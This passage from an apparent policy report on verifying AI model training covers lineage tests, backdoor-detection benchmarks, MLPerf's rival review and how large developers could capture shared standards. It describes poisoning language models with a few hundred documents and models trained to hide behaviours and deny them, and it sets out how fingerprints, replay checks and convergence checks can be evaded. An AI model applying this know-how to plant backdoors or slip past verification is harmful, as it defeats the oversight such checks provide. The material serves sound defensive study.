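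A perfect score on so few pairs is weak evidence that the tool's error rate is low. If the tool wrongly flagged 2 per cent of unrelated pairs as related, it would still have about a one in nine chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them.

Merged models are harder because they have several parents. The usual merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, for example 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of another. The same proportions hold in any sample of positions, so ModelDNA can estimate the recipe from its samples. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were off by at most 0.011. But adding a second parent to the calculation always improves the fit, by around 25 per cent for a fine-tuned model that is not a merge and around 40 per cent for a merge that was fine-tuned afterwards. Bin Adil and Aamir set the limit for calling a model a merge at 30 per cent,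 which leaves a small margin on either side.

### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Lineage matters for security because models can inherit backdoors. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, and others in which specially designed backdoors passed from a teacher model to its student. If investigators find a backdoor in one model, a lineage test can help them find other models derived from it.

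Finding the first one is much harder, since the verifier knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. The backdoor may also depend on very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in all of them, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A trainer therefore can't rely on a large dataset to prevent backdoors. This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, though, and more harmful behaviour might take more documents.

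TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has produced the best-known collections of models for testing backdoor detectors. Its developers train many similar models and put a backdoor in about half of them. In the early rounds, the models classified pictures of invented traffic signs. To insert a backdoor, the developers added a trigger pattern to some of the training pictures and gave those pictures a wrong label. Later rounds cover other kinds of models, including language models. Research teams develop detectors on published models labelled as backdoored or clean, then submit them to the US standards institute NIST, which runs them on models it has kept back.

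One measure is the probability that a detector scores a random altered model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and perfect detection gives 100. However, a detector trained on one round's models can learn how that round's developers make backdoors, so a high score on hidden models from the same round is weak evidence that it would recognise a backdoor made another way.

*BackdoorBench* (2022) tested nine defences for image models against eight kinds of attack. Counting undefended models and variations in the data and architecture, it covered 8,000 combinations. It measures how often the trigger still works after the defence and how well the model still handles ordinary pictures. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) covers language models and includes backdoors made by poisoning data and by changing the weights directly. Its main measure is how often the unwanted behaviour appears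 with and without the trigger. The measures in both benchmarks are of little help to a verifier who wants to know how often a detector wrongly flags clean models.

*AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questions each model with various tools and tries to identify the behaviour. The most useful tools used other models to write a wide range of questions. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not help the agent, so scoring a tool in isolation can overstate its value. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught through example conversations.

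### When most models are clean

In many tampering benchmarks, about half the models are altered. The share is probably much smaller among the models that people download, so an alarm on one of those would be more likely to be false than an alarm in the benchmark.

Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. A company uses it on 1,000 models, of which 10 are tampered with. The test catches 8 of the 10, misses 2, and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 clean models. More than half of the roughly 18 alarms are therefore false. The table shows how the same test performs when tampering is more or less common.

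| Tampered models per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |

The test may still be useful, since investigating 18 models takes much less work than investigating 1,000. But one alarm isn't enough to justify banning a model or accusing its developer. A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 10 false alarms to about 0.1 and still confirm six of the eight true ones, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If both react to the same harmless peculiarity in a model, the second test won't rule out the false alarm.

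Even if a test raises no false alarms, its developers must try it on about 300 clean models before they can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent. Cisco's 56 unrelated pairs and the 107 in LineageBench are too few for this. If run on every model on Hugging Face, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce tens of thousands of wrong accusations.

### What a good benchmark needs

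The most basic requirement for a benchmark is that the correct answers are known, ideally from someone who watched the training or made the models for the benchmark. Documentation can be wrong, as with pythia-2.8b-deduped, and some of it comes from the people whose claims the test is supposed to check. The benchmark also has to define its terms, or two groups will label the same distilled model differently.

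The positive and negative cases should differ only in the property being tested. For membership tests, a random split before training achieves this. For lineage tests, the two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained are a good example because they share an architecture and training data but have different starting weights. For backdoor tests, designers could train each clean model in the same way as an altered one, with harmless documents in place of the poisoned ones. It is also worth running a test that ignores the model, as Das and colleagues did. If it does better than chance, the cases need replacing.

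Some cases have to stay secret, or developers will adjust their tests until they fit the published ones. For tampering, holding back randomly chosen models is not enough, because they resemble the published models. The organisers should also hold back whole methods of tampering, so that the final evaluation includes some that developers have not seen.

Finally, the benchmark needs opponents who know how the test works and try to defeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that beat fingerprints once thought robust, and they don't claim that their own tool can withstand every opponent. The organisers should record how much each evasion damages the model as well as whether it succeeds. Three of the Pythia derivatives that Kuditipudi and colleagues' test nearly missed had lost much of their ability to predict text. A thief gains little from a stolen model that no longer works well, so an evasion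 that leaves the model as good as before is a much more serious failure of the test.

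## Who maintains the standards and benchmarks

A benchmark with secret test cases needs someone to guard the cases and replace them once developers have adapted to them. Software also needs maintenance. Replay tools have to work on each new generation of chips, and Cisco's lineage kit can identify a new base model as a parent only after someone has added that model's fingerprint.

Foundations, standards bodies, public institutes, companies and small research teams all maintain some of these standards and benchmarks. Newer formats also incorporate several older ones. *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the first version of a format for recording what AI agents do, builds on SLSA, SCITT, SPDX and CycloneDX. Its software package came with an in-toto statement and an entry in Sigstore's log.

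| Standard, tool or dataset | Maintainer and funding | Terms of use | Who can change it | Sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant | MLCommons; member companies | open | MLCommons working group | Hugging Face and Kaggle generate files automatically |
| MLPerf Training | MLCommons; member companies | Apache 2.0 for code | MLCommons working group | results in June 2026 |
| SPDX | Linux Foundation; member companies | open | project contributors | part of TRACE, June 2026 |
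| CycloneDX | OWASP, a software-security non-profit; sponsors | open | project contributors | part of TRACE, June 2026 |
| SLSA | OpenSSF; member companies | open | project contributors | part of TRACE, June 2026 |
| OMS | OpenSSF; contributors' employers | open | OpenSSF working group | NVIDIA has signed its NGC models since March 2025 |
| RATS and SCITT | IETF; sponsors and meeting fees | free to read and implement | IETF working groups | new draft building on both, February 2026 |
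| TRACE | Linux Foundation; OPAQUE and partners | CC BY 4.0 (version 0.1) | Linux Foundation has promised neutral governance | handover in August 2026 |
| RepOps | Gensyn | proprietary | Gensyn | OPEN-1B, September 2026 |
| Training Witnesses | Liu and Sharma | obfuscated core program | Liu and Sharma | paper and leaderboard, September 2026 |
| Model Provenance Kit | Cisco | open source | Cisco | release in April 2026 |
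| FlashProve | nobody; Anthropic developed it | open licence | anyone, in their own copy | release in November 2026 |
| TrojAI models | NIST runs the tests; IARPA pays | some models public, others secret | IARPA and NIST | later rounds added language models |
| MIT Supercloud Dataset | researchers at MIT | public | its publishers | labelled jobs added in 2022 |

Foundations or standards bodies maintain most of the formats for describing and signing models. Tools that check the computation itself usually belong to a single company or research team, so they are more likely to disappear when budgets change or people change jobs.

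### Foundations

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit association of companies. Members pay annual fees based on their membership level, and the highest level includes a board seat. OpenSSF, its security branch, has a similar structure. Paying members choose most of the board, but the working groups that write the formats are free and open to anyone.

The people with time for this work often have employers with an interest in the result. Maruseac and colleagues, who introduced the OMS signing format, work at Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. They thank contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others. Maruseac, a Google employee, chairs both the working group and the signing project.

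The Linux Foundation also has an arm for writing specifications, the Joint Development Foundation. Each project there has its own membership and governance. A project's founders complete a membership agreement and a charter, which sets up a steering committee. An outsider therefore has to read the project's charter to find out who can change its standards.

A recent example is the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June. It will turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can test, and let a company reuse its supplier's evidence instead of reassessing everything. Its members include the testing company Nemko, but also OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose models an assessor might have to judge.

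MLCommons, which maintains Croissant and MLPerf, started with a similar mix. According to HPCwire's *Latest MLPerf Results* (2021), its founding board had representatives of Alibaba, Facebook AI, Google, Intel and NVIDIA, and one academic, Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard. Three of those companies make chips that MLPerf compares. More than 15 of the 50 or so founding members were start-ups and small companies.

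### Standards bodies and public institutes

The IETF has no members. Engineers take part as individuals, mostly on public mailing lists, and pay only if they attend meetings. Working groups decide by rough consensus rather than by vote. The chair judges whether there is rough consensus, which means that the group has dealt with the objections even if some people still disagree. A company therefore can't get its way just by sending more engineers, though it can afford to keep them in the discussion for years.

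This process can be slow. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) still described SCITT, the project for registering signed statements in public logs, as a draft. The IETF had already published RATS, the framework for hardware attestation, as an RFC.

The IETF's name on a draft does not mean the IETF endorses it. This applies to Sharif's chain of training records and to IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft of a format for recording the conversations and tool use of AI agents. *Verifiable ACRs* builds on both SCITT and RATS, which is some evidence that other engineers find them useful.

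NIST, the US standards institute, is a taxpayer-funded government agency. Its staff decide what to publish, usually after inviting public comments. Companies can comment but don't buy seats or cast votes. This makes public institutes good candidates for running secret tests, since a developer would be reluctant to let a competitor hold the secret test models. NIST already runs such tests for backdoor detectors in the TrojAI programme. But a government can cut an institute's budget or change its priorities, and developers in other countries may not trust the institute.

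### Laboratories and firms

A single company can publish a tool without waiting for a committee, but outsiders have no say in what happens to it. Gensyn developed RepOps, the library that lets different chips reproduce OPEN-1B's training exactly. It lists auditable AI models as part of its business, so it benefits if others adopt its auditing method. That gives it a reason to keep the software working, but also to keep the source code private. If Gensyn stopped maintaining RepOps, volunteers could still use the published data and checkpoints, but they couldn't easily adapt the library to new chips.

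The Training Witnesses leaderboard depends even more on its developers, because they control the signing keys. Another group would need those keys to continue the leaderboard, though it could build its own without them.

### How competitors check each other's training runs

MLPerf Training, a speed contest mainly between makers of chips and servers, is a working example of shared checks among companies that don't trust one another. Each test specifies a dataset and a target quality and measures how long a system takes to reach that target, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*. In one test, a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trains on a collection of web text called C4 until its prediction error falls to a set level.

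A working group writes reference code for each test. Submitters can rewrite this code for their own chips, but in the closed division, which is for like-for-like comparisons, they must use the same model as the reference code and can change only a few settings. For one language-model test, AMD lists these settings as the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up.

Training times vary by chance, so submitters repeat each test. MLCommons discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. Dell Technologies lists 40 runs for a medical imaging test but only three for a large language model, so the middle run alone determines the language model's result. MLCommons expects averaged results to still vary by very roughly 2.5 per cent for image tests and 5 per cent for others.

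The review rules MLCommons used in 2024 required a log of every run, along with the code, the scripts and a description of the machines. The code had to show how the submitter prepared and ordered the data, set the initial weights, updated the model and measured its quality. Much of this would also belong in a provenance record for a commercial model.

A package checker then confirms that each submission meets the formal requirements of the closed division. A second program compares the model's learning speed with reference convergence points, which record how much training the reference code needs to reach the target.

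MLCommons adjusts a result when a submission reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than expected. Faster chips shorten each pass, but they shouldn't reduce the number of passes. If a model learns much faster than the reference, the submitter may have been lucky or changed something that the rules don't allow, such as the starting weights. Suppose the reference code needs ten passes, and a submission with the same settings reaches the target after eight passes in 40 minutes. At five minutes per pass, the submission would count as 50 minutes.

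### Review by rivals

All submitters have the same deadline, and none sees the others' results before it passes. After that, every submitter can inspect all the results and code, while the public can see neither. MLCommons ranks submitters by their number of results and pairs neighbours in the ranking to review each other. If the number of submitters is odd, the last three review one another.

The 2024 schedule allows one week for filing objections, one for deciding them and one for corrections. A submitter who objects to a rival's code has to cite the lines and the rule they break. If the rival accepts the objection, it fixes the code. Otherwise the review committee decides.

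The committee consists of the chairs of the relevant working groups, MLCommons' executive director, the president of its board and a representative of each submitter. It tries to reach a consensus. If that fails, each submitting organisation has one vote, whatever its size. Submitters can vote on objections to their own results. MLCommons defends this as a "balance of interests", since their competitors vote too. Someone who has not submitted results breaks any tie. If no such person is able and willing, a random number generator is used.

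Submitters can also exclude a result they judge deceptive, but this takes two thirds of the votes, rounded up (14 votes with 20 submitters). The committee may overlook an error that changes performance by less than 2 per cent and doesn't affect the ranking, as long as the submitter agrees to fix it next time.

Rivals can copy each other's settings during the review and resubmit, provided they declare it. This makes the contest fairer, because a company can't win just by finding better settings for the same model. But it also means that submitting a result reveals a company's settings to its competitors, and a commercial developer would probably refuse to let competitors read and reuse its training code.

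The discussions stay confidential, and MLCommons later deletes the private collection of submissions. Outsiders see the final code and results but not the objections, so they can't count the errors rivals found or judge whether the committee treated a small company as strictly as a large one.

### Corrections after publication

Under the 2024 schedule, a submitter can withdraw a result until the Wednesday of the third week, a week before publication. After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result by email. At least four working-group chairs screen the complaint. If they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report that includes the submitter's response. The rules are aimed at errors whose correction would reduce the submission's performance by more than 5 per cent.

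Companies may submit previews of systems that are not yet on sale, but they must resubmit the systems once they are available. If a company fails to do so, or the product is slower than the preview by more than chance can explain, MLCommons marks the earlier result as invalid.

MLCommons keeps a public change log of results that it has modified or invalidated. It also corrects other errors. On 16 June, the day it published the latest round, it fixed the names of two companies in the press release (MLCommons, 2026).

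MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also govern how companies advertise their scores. A company may call a result verified if MLCommons has reviewed it, and must otherwise call it unverified. Either way, it must name the organisation that produced the result, the benchmark version and the system. A developer who claims to have trained a model only on licensed data faces no comparable rule about the word "verified".

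### What an MLPerf result leaves unchecked

A verified MLPerf result is good evidence that a system trained a known model to a known standard in the stated time. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* contrasts such results with a company's claim to beat NVIDIA on a test that did not control how each provider ran the model. Competitors have an incentive to find errors because they can lose sales to a rival with an inflated score. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), in which submitters comment on their own results, includes a claim that AMD's chips are competitive with NVIDIA's.

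Outsiders can also try to repeat some results. AMD has published instructions and a ready-made software package for its latest fine-tuning result. The model alone needs about 270 gigabytes of disk space, and confirming the speed requires the same kind of chips.

None of this would reveal that a developer had trained a commercial chatbot on pirated books, because that training run is never entered in the contest. Even if it were, there would be no reference code for a new secret model, so nobody could say how quickly it should learn. The check also looks only for models that learn too fast, so it could miss a backdoor planted with a few hundred poisoned documents, which could leave the model reaching its target no sooner than before.

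The review also relies on logs from the submitter's own machines. The rules require rivals to review each other's submissions, but don't make them replay any training steps. A rival would notice a forbidden change in the submitted code, but might not notice that the submitter had run different code.

Optional measurements are another weak point. MLPerf lets submitters report how much power a training run uses, but in the round IEEE Spectrum covered, only Lenovo did, so comparison was impossible. Anyone hoping to compare power readings with declared training compute should expect most companies to skip optional measurements.

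MLPerf could still help with verification, because its tests use known data and models and its submitters already publish code and logs. An independent group could take some of these runs, secretly add data to a few or skip some steps, and ask developers of verification tools to find the altered ones. Many checks of training still lack a shared benchmark of this kind. MLCommons already has the reference code, file formats and review procedure for one, but its members would have to agree to test for dishonesty as well as speed.

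### How TRACE moved from a vendor to a foundation

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, led the development of TRACE. The format combines evidence from protected hardware with a record of which software an AI agent ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. Its example record contains a hash of the model's weights and an SLSA level for the software build, but TRACE does not verify how the weights were trained.

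OPAQUE presented TRACE in June 2026 at the Confidential Computing Summit, which it created and now hosts with the Linux Foundation. The package was a developer preview, and its maintainers planned to submit the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. In July, OPAQUE (2026) announced that it had joined the Agentic AI Foundation and the Appia Foundation. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) accepted TRACE and promised it "vendor-neutral governance".

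AMD, Intel and Microsoft supported the project, as did the Technology Innovation Institute (2026), a research organisation in Abu Dhabi. The institute will help define the specification and provide a reference environment for governments and others who want to run AI on infrastructure they control.

According to the original announcements, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. It is now unclear where engineers should propose changes to the format.

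The handover gave the Linux Foundation responsibility for governance. Version 0.1 already had a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text with credit, so the main change is in who decides which version is official. But the Linux Foundation named no steering committee and set out no voting rules in its announcement, and OPAQUE stated on the same day that its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads TRACE.

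OPAQUE also kept its products. Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* describes a commercial platform alongside the open standard, with cryptography from the Abu Dhabi institute. If customers start to demand TRACE records, producing them will require protected hardware and software. OPAQUE sells the software, and AMD and Intel sell suitable processors.

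This interest doesn't make TRACE a bad format, and a company is more likely to pay engineers to write a format if it expects to sell products. A neutral owner is most useful when the interests of vendors and users conflict, for example if a cheaper kind of evidence would be enough but vendors don't want to allow it. TRACE has not yet publicly faced such a conflict.

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in its first ten weeks. The count shows some interest but doesn't measure how many organisations use the software, since automated systems can download the same package many times a day.

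### Tools without a maintainer

Anthropic released FlashProve, its prototype for proving which model produced an answer, as an unmaintained research artifact. This is a reasonable way to share research, because others can study the method and build on it without Anthropic promising maintenance it might not deliver.

FlashProve would be a poor basis for a rule that companies have to follow. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm some of FlashProve's security properties. Ticong explains that these guarantees do not automatically extend to the fast software that customers would use to check an answer. A bug in that software could make it accept a false proof, and nobody has committed to looking for such bugs or fixing them.

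The open licence lets anyone fix their own copy of the software. But if three groups fix it in different ways, a provider and its customer have to agree on which version to use. Someone also has to tell the users of the other copies when a serious error is found. A foundation or public institute could take on this role even if it did not write the software.

People notice when a tool stops working, but an abandoned benchmark can do harm unnoticed because it still produces scores. The MIT Supercloud recordings, for example, predate the chips in current data centres, so a detector that does well on them may fail on newer machines. TrojAI's organisers have dealt with this problem by adding rounds with other kinds of models, and each new round costs money.

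### Money for shared tools

Companies have committed money to related work. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a joint effort to find and fix security flaws in widely used open-source software. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI are among the founding members, who promised engineers, expertise and funding. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and supply security fixes.

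Verification tools could benefit from Akrites, since they rely on the same open-source libraries as other software. Akrites is less likely to adopt the tools themselves, because it concentrates on software that banks, hospitals, power grids and AI laboratories already depend on, and few organisations depend on a program that replays training steps. Security fixes alone would also not keep such a program useful, because someone would still have to adapt it to new chips and number formats.

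The computing costs of a public audit can be modest. Replaying all of OPEN-1B takes one H100 about two and a half years, or roughly 22,000 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that costs about $55,000. A foundation could pay for it once and publish the result, instead of waiting for 810 volunteers. Salaries for even a small team to maintain the software would exceed that every year.

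Akrites' founders agreed to share the cost of maintaining software because they all use it and all suffer if it fails. Developers have a weaker incentive to support shared verification tools, because each would benefit from its competitors having to prove their claims but bear the cost and risk of proving its own. Customers, insurers and governments have a clearer reason to pay for the tools because they would rely on the proofs. IARPA's funding of TrojAI shows that a government agency can pay for test models and leave the testing to a separate institute.

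## How large developers could capture shared protocols, and what prevents it

Large AI developers can pay for shared verification tools more easily than anyone else, but they are also the companies these tools are supposed to check. They capture a standard or benchmark when they gain control of it, whether openly or gradually. This can happen without a conspiracy. For example, a company might send more people to meetings than others do, fund a test on terms that suit it, or make the only chip that can produce the required evidence.

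There is no well-known case of capture in training verification, where hardly anyone uses shared standards yet. Most of the cases below concern tests of what models can do, or general standards for AI and the web. Applying them to training verification is an inference that seems reasonable because many of the same companies take part, but training standards could be easier or harder to capture.

### Filling the committees

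The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems but leaves the technical details to standards. A company that follows a standard the European Commission has approved for this purpose is legally presumed to comply. JTC 21, a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and vote on its drafts.

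JTC 21 doesn't publish its experts' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other public pages to identify 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It had no official statistics, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

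Both counts may be right. The Commission had told the campaign group that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, so the LinkedIn search missed over a quarter of them. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 39 and 68 per cent, depending on where the missing experts worked. The questionnaire may also have counted some consultants as independents. Companies other than consultancies made up only 38 per cent of the campaign group's sample.

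A headcount can also understate a company's influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries made very similar points at a meeting and turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position the national body agreed on, but also helps to shape it. Smaller organisations have trouble getting started, and an expert from one non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

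The committee's dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, shows what a company can gain from this work. A Microsoft employee edited both the standard and the corresponding European project. According to an expert who took part, large US technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt the standard. But it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission examined the standard and found it unsuitable.

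The attempt failed because a public authority read the text and had the power to reject it. The dispute still delayed work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Definitions would matter just as much in a training standard. For example, a committee could exclude discarded versions of a model from the compute total, as the Frontier Model Forum's brief does, and few outsiders would notice the clause.

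Outsiders still can't easily follow these discussions. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman treats public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership as unresolved.

### Paying for the test and practising in private

OpenAI commissioned most of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns these problems and has the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

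Epoch AI later regretted not being more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. In a statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, it acknowledged that its contract had limited what it could say and mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

Competitors did not have the same access and had to take OpenAI's word that it kept the agreement, though this is not evidence that OpenAI broke it. A record of the kind Liu and Sharma propose would have let OpenAI show that its training data did not contain the problems word for word. The same arrangement would do more damage in a benchmark for verification tools. A developer that paid for doctored training runs, and knew which ones were doctored, could study which forgeries the tools miss.

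Some companies also get more attempts than others. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case it found, a company tested 27 private versions before a release.

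Publishing only the best version's score overstates how good that version is, even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves a score up or down by 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputed some of the paper's figures. Singh and colleagues put the share of open-source models at 8.8 per cent. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent and noted that the lower figure omits models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public. It also rejected the claim that private testing can raise a score by more than 100 points. These objections affect the size of the advantage, but they don't justify letting a few companies hide their weaker results.

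The critics also had an interest in the matter. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes them explaining that they became suspicious when their own model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than commercial models.

Private attempts would be especially harmful in an audit of training. If a check catches a certain kind of false run 90 per cent of the time, and a developer can try 27 such runs in private, the chance that at least one passes is 94 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. Liu and Sharma's rule that an abandoned run counts as a failure would prevent this, but only if the register's operator applies it to large developers too.

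### Choosing the conditions

How a test is set up can matter as much as its questions. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a benchmark's puzzles with the organiser's standard software but 95 per cent with software that its developer designed.

Both scores may be accurate, but only the first can be fairly compared with the scores of other models tested on the standard software. If the developer could choose which score to publish, it would publish only the 95 per cent.

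Training checks have settings of this kind too. If a verifier replays a random 10 per cent of training steps, a trainer who falsifies ten steps has a 35 per cent chance of escaping detection. If developers persuaded a committee to lower the rate to 1 per cent to save money, that chance would rise to 90 per cent. The standard could truthfully describe the check as random replay at either rate.

### Costs, keys and chips

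A strict standard can also help large companies, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more business. A verification system that cost $2 million to set up would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but triple the cost of a $1 million one.

Evidence of this effect comes from privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites as the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. A week later, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

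Large companies can also keep their costs down by writing the first draft of a standard, because they have less to change if the final text stays close to their existing policies. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies as a starting point.

Controlling keys gives a company more direct power. Google's Play Integrity service lets an Android app check whether a phone runs software that Google has certified. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android with extra security features, fails the stricter checks because Google has not certified it, so some banking apps will not run on it.

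A chip manufacturer could have similar power over training records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that the hardware for attested AI training is "proprietary to a handful of vendors", and argue that international verification can't depend on any single firm's supply chain. If a standard accepted evidence from only one manufacturer's chips, that manufacturer could stop a trainer from producing valid records by revoking the chips' keys. The manufacturer might also be a competitor, since NVIDIA trains its own Nemotron models and Google designs many of the chips on which it trains Gemini.

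### The case for letting developers take part

A committee without developers would probably write a worse standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that private companies are the main users of those specifications.

The argument is even stronger for training verification, because few outsiders have ever run a cluster of thousands of chips. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead of Training Witnesses on two GPUs, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of determinism on eight. Large developers know how often runs crash and how often chips make unnoticed errors. A committee that guessed these rates could set a tolerance so tight that honest trainers fail, or so loose that forgers pass.

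Developers can also ignore a voluntary standard. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, spent years on Do Not Track, a browser setting that lets users ask websites not to track them across the web. Most sites ignored it, and the consortium closed the working group in 2019. California later required many businesses to honour a similar signal, Global Privacy Control.

Until customers or governments demand compliance, developers can seriously threaten a training standard by refusing to follow it. But they can be involved in developing the standard without having the final say. They can propose text, try the software on their clusters and report problems, while people who don't work for them set the tolerances and choose the test cases.

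### Independent software and several roots of trust

Most safeguards against capture make it harder for one company to control every part of a check. One safeguard is to require two independent implementations, which are programs written by separate teams from the published text. The IETF requires this before a specification can become a full Internet Standard. If part of the text is vague, or works only with one company's private library, the second team will probably discover this when its program gives different results.

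The rule has stopped a standard before. In 2010, W3C gave up on Web SQL, a way for web pages to store data, because every browser maker that supported it used the same database software, SQLite.

Programs that seem independent can share a weakness. Two replay tools from different teams could both use NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and repeat its errors. Their results could also match because both follow the same bad rule. If developers have managed to exclude synthetic data from the standard's definition of training data, both tools will ignore it.

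Using several roots of trust prevents one key holder from deciding alone which records are valid, but only if the verifier requires more than one signature. Suppose each of three key holders has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest or hacked, independently of the others. If any one signature is enough, the chance that a false record could be approved is 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key holder. If two must sign, it falls to 0.7 per cent. Requiring all three would lower it to about 0.01 per cent, but then any one key holder could block a true record.

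These figures are too optimistic if the key holders have the same owner, supplier or government. Three processors from one factory could all share a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main problems with security features in chips. They propose research on scanning finished chips to compare their layout with the published design. They also suggest that if a verification system can punish violations, for example by disabling chips, several parties should have to approve the punishment.

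The best protection is a check that needs no secret key. Anyone who replays a step of OPEN-1B and gets the published hash has evidence that doesn't depend on a signature, although they still have to trust the replay software.

### Splitting the secret test cases

Secret test cases stop developers from tuning a verification tool to the answers, but they give a lot of power to whoever keeps them. An organiser could split the job among three custodians, such as a university, a public institute and a civil society group, each of which would write its own cases and publish a separate score. If a developer obtained one custodian's cases, its tool would score suspiciously better on that set than on the other two.

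This works for large leaks but not for small ones. Suppose each custodian has 50 doctored runs and a tool normally detects 60 per cent of them. If the tool's developer learns the answers to ten of one custodian's runs, the tool's expected score on that set rises to 68 per cent. With only 50 runs in a set, chance alone often causes a difference of that size. Larger sets would help, but every doctored run takes computing time.

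The cases also stop being secret if a custodian sends them to the developer during the test and asks for answers. It is better for the developer to hand over the tool and let the custodian run it, as NIST does with backdoor detectors. Even FrontierMath's holdout set was only partly secret, because OpenAI was to receive the questions and could have asked mathematicians to solve them.

### Rules about money

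A benchmark organisation has to cap the combined share of its budget that comes from the developers whose claims it checks. A cap on each company of, say, 20 per cent would let the organisation survive if an angry sponsor left, but five developers could each pay 20 per cent, and all five might want a looser check. The combined cap also has to include free computing time and staff on loan, which can be worth more than cash.

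The terms of a sponsor's contract may matter more than the amount it pays. OpenAI's influence over FrontierMath came largely from owning the problems and having the solutions. A sponsor could pay the same amount without owning the test cases, seeing the answers or approving publication.

Recusal means that people with an interest in a decision take no part in it. MLPerf partly does the opposite. Submitters can vote on objections to their own results, and the organisers count on rivals to outvote them. That can work in a contest over speed, where one company's gain is another's loss. It would work less well if all the developers on a committee wanted to keep their data private.

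Recusal also requires knowing who works for whom. Corporate Europe Observatory found that consultants on JTC 21 did not have to declare publicly whose interests they were paid to represent. A recusal rule that covers only employees would miss these consultants. If a field is so small that every expert has worked for one of the developers, strict recusal could leave no one to make decisions.

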